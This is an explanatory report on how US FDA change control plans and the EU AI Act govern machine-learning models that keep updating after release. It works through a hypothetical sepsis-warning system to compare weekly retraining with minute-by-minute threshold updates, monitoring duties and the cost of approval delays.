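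Three runs are too few to show how often these differences would recur. Neither the daily updates nor the faster ones had to pass a release gate, so the study shows the effect of updating more often but not of testing. Khuat and colleagues recommend updating as soon as a laboratory value is available. They accept the risk because trained operators verify the values before they are stored. In a plant that sends results straight from the instrument to the model, nobody would have caught the faulty +5.

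## Rules for changing a model after release

Regulators usually assess a product once, before sale, and expect the maker to keep selling the same thing. A model that learns in use differs from the assessed version after its first update. Under similar American and European rules, the maker describes future changes in advance, the assessor examines that description together with the product, and changes that stay within it need no new approval. Neither set of rules limits how often a model may change, so real-time updates can comply if the maker can show beforehand how much they could change the model.

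Suppose a company sells software that warns nurses when a hospital patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. The model uses temperature, pulse and blood tests, and doctors confirm or rule out sepsis about two days later. The company wants to keep training the model on data from new patients.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices, including software, before sale. Each later change to a model may need its own application, as the National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance PCCP* explains. A manufacturer can avoid this by submitting a predetermined change control plan with the device, which lets it make the changes listed in the plan without applying again. Healthcare Dive traces the idea to a 2019 FDA discussion paper.

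The current guidance, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends three parts. For the sepsis alarm, they might contain the following:

| Part of the plan | Contents for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Retrain the same network every week on new patients, and send the same version to every hospital |
| Modification protocol | Sources of data, training procedure, tests and pass marks, installation and rollback |
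| Impact assessment | Benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined, and how the tests control the risks |

According to *FDA Issues Guidance On AI For Medical Devices* (2025), a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, the manufacturer also lists how often changes will occur, whether they are automatic or manual, and whether they are global or local. Local changes require more testing, because if 50 hospitals each let their own copy learn, the company soon has 50 different models to test.

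The plan can cover continuous learning. The National Law Review's *FDA Releases Long-Anticipated Guidance* notes that the guidance applies both to changes software makes automatically and to those that need a person's decision. Automatic updates need guardrails, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024).

The company has to set the pass marks before it sees any results. It might require 95% confidence that a new version finds at least 80% of sepsis cases. A version that finds 340 of 400 stored cases passes, because the lower confidence limit is about 82%. One that finds 85 of 100 has the same measured rate but fails, because its lower limit is only 79%. The company also needs a limit on false alarms, since these can rise while the AUC stays the same. If a version fails, the old one stays in service.

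The plan doesn't cover changes to the intended use, so the company couldn't use it to extend the alarm from adults to children, or to let the software order antibiotics instead of warning a nurse. RAPS (2024), a society for regulatory specialists, reports that a manufacturer must make another submission, including the new plan, to modify an authorised plan. The company would therefore have to go back to the FDA before lowering a pass mark or moving from weekly updates to updates every minute.

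Another rule prevents a series of small updates from becoming the standard for new devices without a full review. Many devices reach the American market through a route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the manufacturer must compare the new one with the version from before those changes, RAPS reports. The changed version can be used for comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

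There is little evidence that AI medical devices learn continuously in practice. Healthcare Dive, reporting on the guidance of December 2024, described the AI devices then on the market as "locked", meaning their algorithms couldn't change in use. IntuitionLabs' *FDA PCCP Guide for AI/ML Software as a Medical Device*, a weaker source because it comes from a vendor, also says that most devices remain locked and only a small fraction use change control plans. A count of authorised plans wouldn't show how many devices learn in use, because a plan can cover only occasional manual retraining.

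### Substantial modification under the EU AI Act

Most of the duties in the European Union's AI Act of 2024 concern high-risk systems. These include systems for uses that the act lists, such as credit scoring and hiring, and AI in certain regulated products, such as many medical devices. The provider is usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name. Before sale, the provider must put the system through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets requirements on data, accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight.

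The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The dates that matter for updates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the European Commission's guidance on monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for listed uses, such as credit scoring |
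| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The amendment did not alter the rules on changing a system. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. Article 43(4), reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment after such a change. For systems that continue to learn, it exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation. The European Commission's *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the act, adds that the initial assessment must have covered those changes. A note that the model "will keep learning" would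 hardly be enough, since it doesn't specify any particular change.

Recital 128 describes continued learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". Weekly versions that engineers train and approve by hand may not fit that description, but they can still avoid a new assessment because the definition of substantial modification excludes changes planned in the initial assessment. The act sets no numerical limit on how much a model may change, so the provider has to propose and justify limits. A medical device must also satisfy European device law, which according to IntuitionLabs has no formal equivalent of the FDA's plan yet.

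A hospital that retrains the alarm on its own patients' data may take on the provider's duties. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), an analysis by a Brussels think tank, notes that anyone whose modification results in a high-risk system may become its new provider. Under the amended act, the original company then stops being the provider of that system, but normally has to give the new provider documentation, information about known failure modes and technical access.

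Systems on the market before the high-risk duties begin are exempt from them until their design changes significantly, unless the systems are intended for public authorities. This gives a provider a reason to hold back a useful update to keep the exemption. The original act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But an older system has never had a conformity assessment under the act, so its provider can't point to changes planned in one, and it is hard to predict which retraining would end the exemption.

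Many factory models will fall outside the high-risk rules. The amended act excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A camera that checks the paint on pump housings would be exempt, but one that looks for cracks might not be if a burst housing could injure someone.

Under the amendment, most of the act also no longer applies directly to machinery. Instead, the Commission must add matching requirements to the machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the act's rules on accuracy, logs and monitoring, but the amendment doesn't list Article 43 among the rules they must reflect. Machine makers therefore can't assume that Article 43's exemption for predetermined changes will apply to them, and have to check the machinery regulation's own rules on modification.

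### Feedback loops and monitoring duties

Article 15 of the AI Act sets a separate duty for providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn. They must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures.

The sepsis alarm could create the same kind of loop as the bearing that technicians replace before it fails. If a warning leads to early antibiotics and the patient never develops sepsis, the warning looks like a false alarm in the record. The company could have doctors judge these cases from blood samples taken before treatment, and leave out any they can't judge. It would also need to check whether warnings become rarer for patients whom doctors usually treat early. The amended act makes some of this work easier by letting providers use sensitive personal data, such as ethnic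 origin, under strict conditions to find and correct bias.

Article 72, reproduced in Springlex's *Post-market monitoring by providers and post-market monitoring plan for high-risk AI systems* (2024), requires providers to collect, document and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must let them judge whether the system still complies. Hospitals hold the diagnoses that serve as labels for the sepsis alarm, so the company needs an agreement with them to receive those diagnoses.

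The provider must write a monitoring plan and include it in the technical documentation. The Commission was due to impose a standard template, but under the amendment it will publish a voluntary one. Providers can therefore fit the plan to their own system, though they will be less sure what an authority will accept.

### NIST's survey of monitoring problems

The law requires monitoring, but experts don't agree on how to do it. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) collects their difficulties in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 800-4). The team first reviewed 23 papers. It then held three workshops in April and May 2025, with about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies, and extended the review to 87 papers. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme.

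The result is a list of six kinds of monitoring, which for the sepsis alarm would raise questions like these:

| Category | Question for the sepsis alarm |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still find as many sepsis cases? |
| Operational | Do warnings reach every ward on time? |
| Human factors | Do nurses understand the warnings and act on them? |
| Security | Could someone tamper with the model or its data? |
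| Compliance | Has every version stayed within the authorised plan? |
| Large-scale impacts | Are patients better off across all the hospitals? |

Rao and colleagues distinguish gaps, which have had too little attention, from barriers, which are known obstacles. They list detecting degradation and drift, the lack of reliable ground truth, and the effort of tracking a system over long periods as barriers. They count setting baselines and alarm thresholds as a gap, along with the lack of systematic ways to compare models. A company writing a change plan needs these baselines and thresholds, so it has to work them out itself.

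One workshop participant asked how linking monitoring more closely to intervention affects drift monitoring. This question matters most for real-time updates, because a model's continued learning can keep an alarm from detecting a change. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the findings, also lists how often to monitor as an open question.

The survey shows what specialists worry about, but not how often each problem occurs or which method solves it. It also focuses on generative AI, although Rao and colleagues consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning.

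### A weekly model and a model that changes every minute

Under either set of rules, the sepsis company could defend both update schedules, but it would need different evidence:

| | Updated weekly | Updated every minute |
|---|---|---|
| Versions a year | 52 | 525,600 |
| Determined in advance | Data sources, training procedure, pass marks | The part of the model that may change, and its permitted range |
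| Test | Each version, before release | The whole range before sale, then the current version every night |
| Release decision | An engineer signs the test report | Software applies fixed rules |
| Records | Training data, snapshot, results and approver for each version | Regular snapshots, every change in between, and the change number behind each warning |
| Limits | Pass marks, and a maximum difference from the assessed version | The same, plus hard bounds and automatic rollback |

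The weekly model easily meets the rules, because the company can keep 52 test reports a year and an inspector could read them all. Each report should also compare the new version with the one the regulator assessed, to catch small losses that add up.

For the model that changes every minute, the company could freeze the network and let software adjust only the warning threshold. For example, the normal threshold might be 0.60, and the software could move it between 0.55 and 0.65. The alarm misses the most cases at 0.65 and gives the most false alarms at 0.55. If both limits pass on the same stored patients, every threshold between them passes too, so two tests are enough no matter how often the software changes the threshold. The same approach works for a factory model with a bounded correction, such as the soft sensor's 3-unit limit.

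If every parameter in the network could change, the company could no longer test just the two ends of a range. Quick tests on stored patient data would miss the newest patients, whose diagnoses won't arrive for another two days. The company would have to persuade the assessor that every version allowed by its limits on total change is safe, which is much harder.

The AI Act also requires the company, as a provider, to keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. The model would go through about 260,000 versions in that time.

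All this extra work would gain the company only a few days. With weekly updates and one day of testing, the newest diagnosis the model has learned from is on average about six and a half days old. With updates every minute, it is still two days old.

### Whether the rules hold back useful updates

Critics of such rules argue that delaying a better version for approval harms patients. Suppose the hospitals see 100 sepsis cases a day, and each routine update would help find one more case every two days. A 90-day review would then cause 45 missed warnings per update. If 5% of updates are faulty, and a faulty one misses ten extra cases a day for 30 days before anyone notices, even a perfect review would prevent only 15 missed warnings per update on average. With these figures, reviewing every routine update would do more harm than good.

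Change plans are generally meant to avoid separate reviews. A one-week test under a plan would lead to three or four missed warnings and, if it caught 80% of faulty versions, prevent 12. A separate review makes sense for changes that the routine test can't judge. If such a change had a 50% chance of the same fault, the review would prevent up to 150 missed warnings but still cause 45.

The plans require a company to foresee its changes, document them and pay for the tests, which is harder for a small firm. One participant in the NIST workshops complained that months can pass before an organisation approves even a simple field study. Another asked why anyone should trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when there are so many compliance failures, which is an argument for keeping some outside review.

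The high-risk rules won't delay updates for most users. The AI Act doesn't classify ordinary video recommendation or payment-fraud detection as high-risk, and the best evidence for updating within minutes comes from recommendation and advertising. Fast updates are usually less urgent in medicine, since Ji and colleagues found that a model trained on the latest year of insurance records was rarely much better than the previous year's model.

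However, most of the exceptions came in 2020, when the pandemic changed hospital care within weeks. In such a year, a slow approval could do damage, and a plan written for weekly retraining might not cover the change doctors needed. The sepsis company could prepare by having a wider range of thresholds assessed in advance, for use only in an emergency and after a doctor approves.
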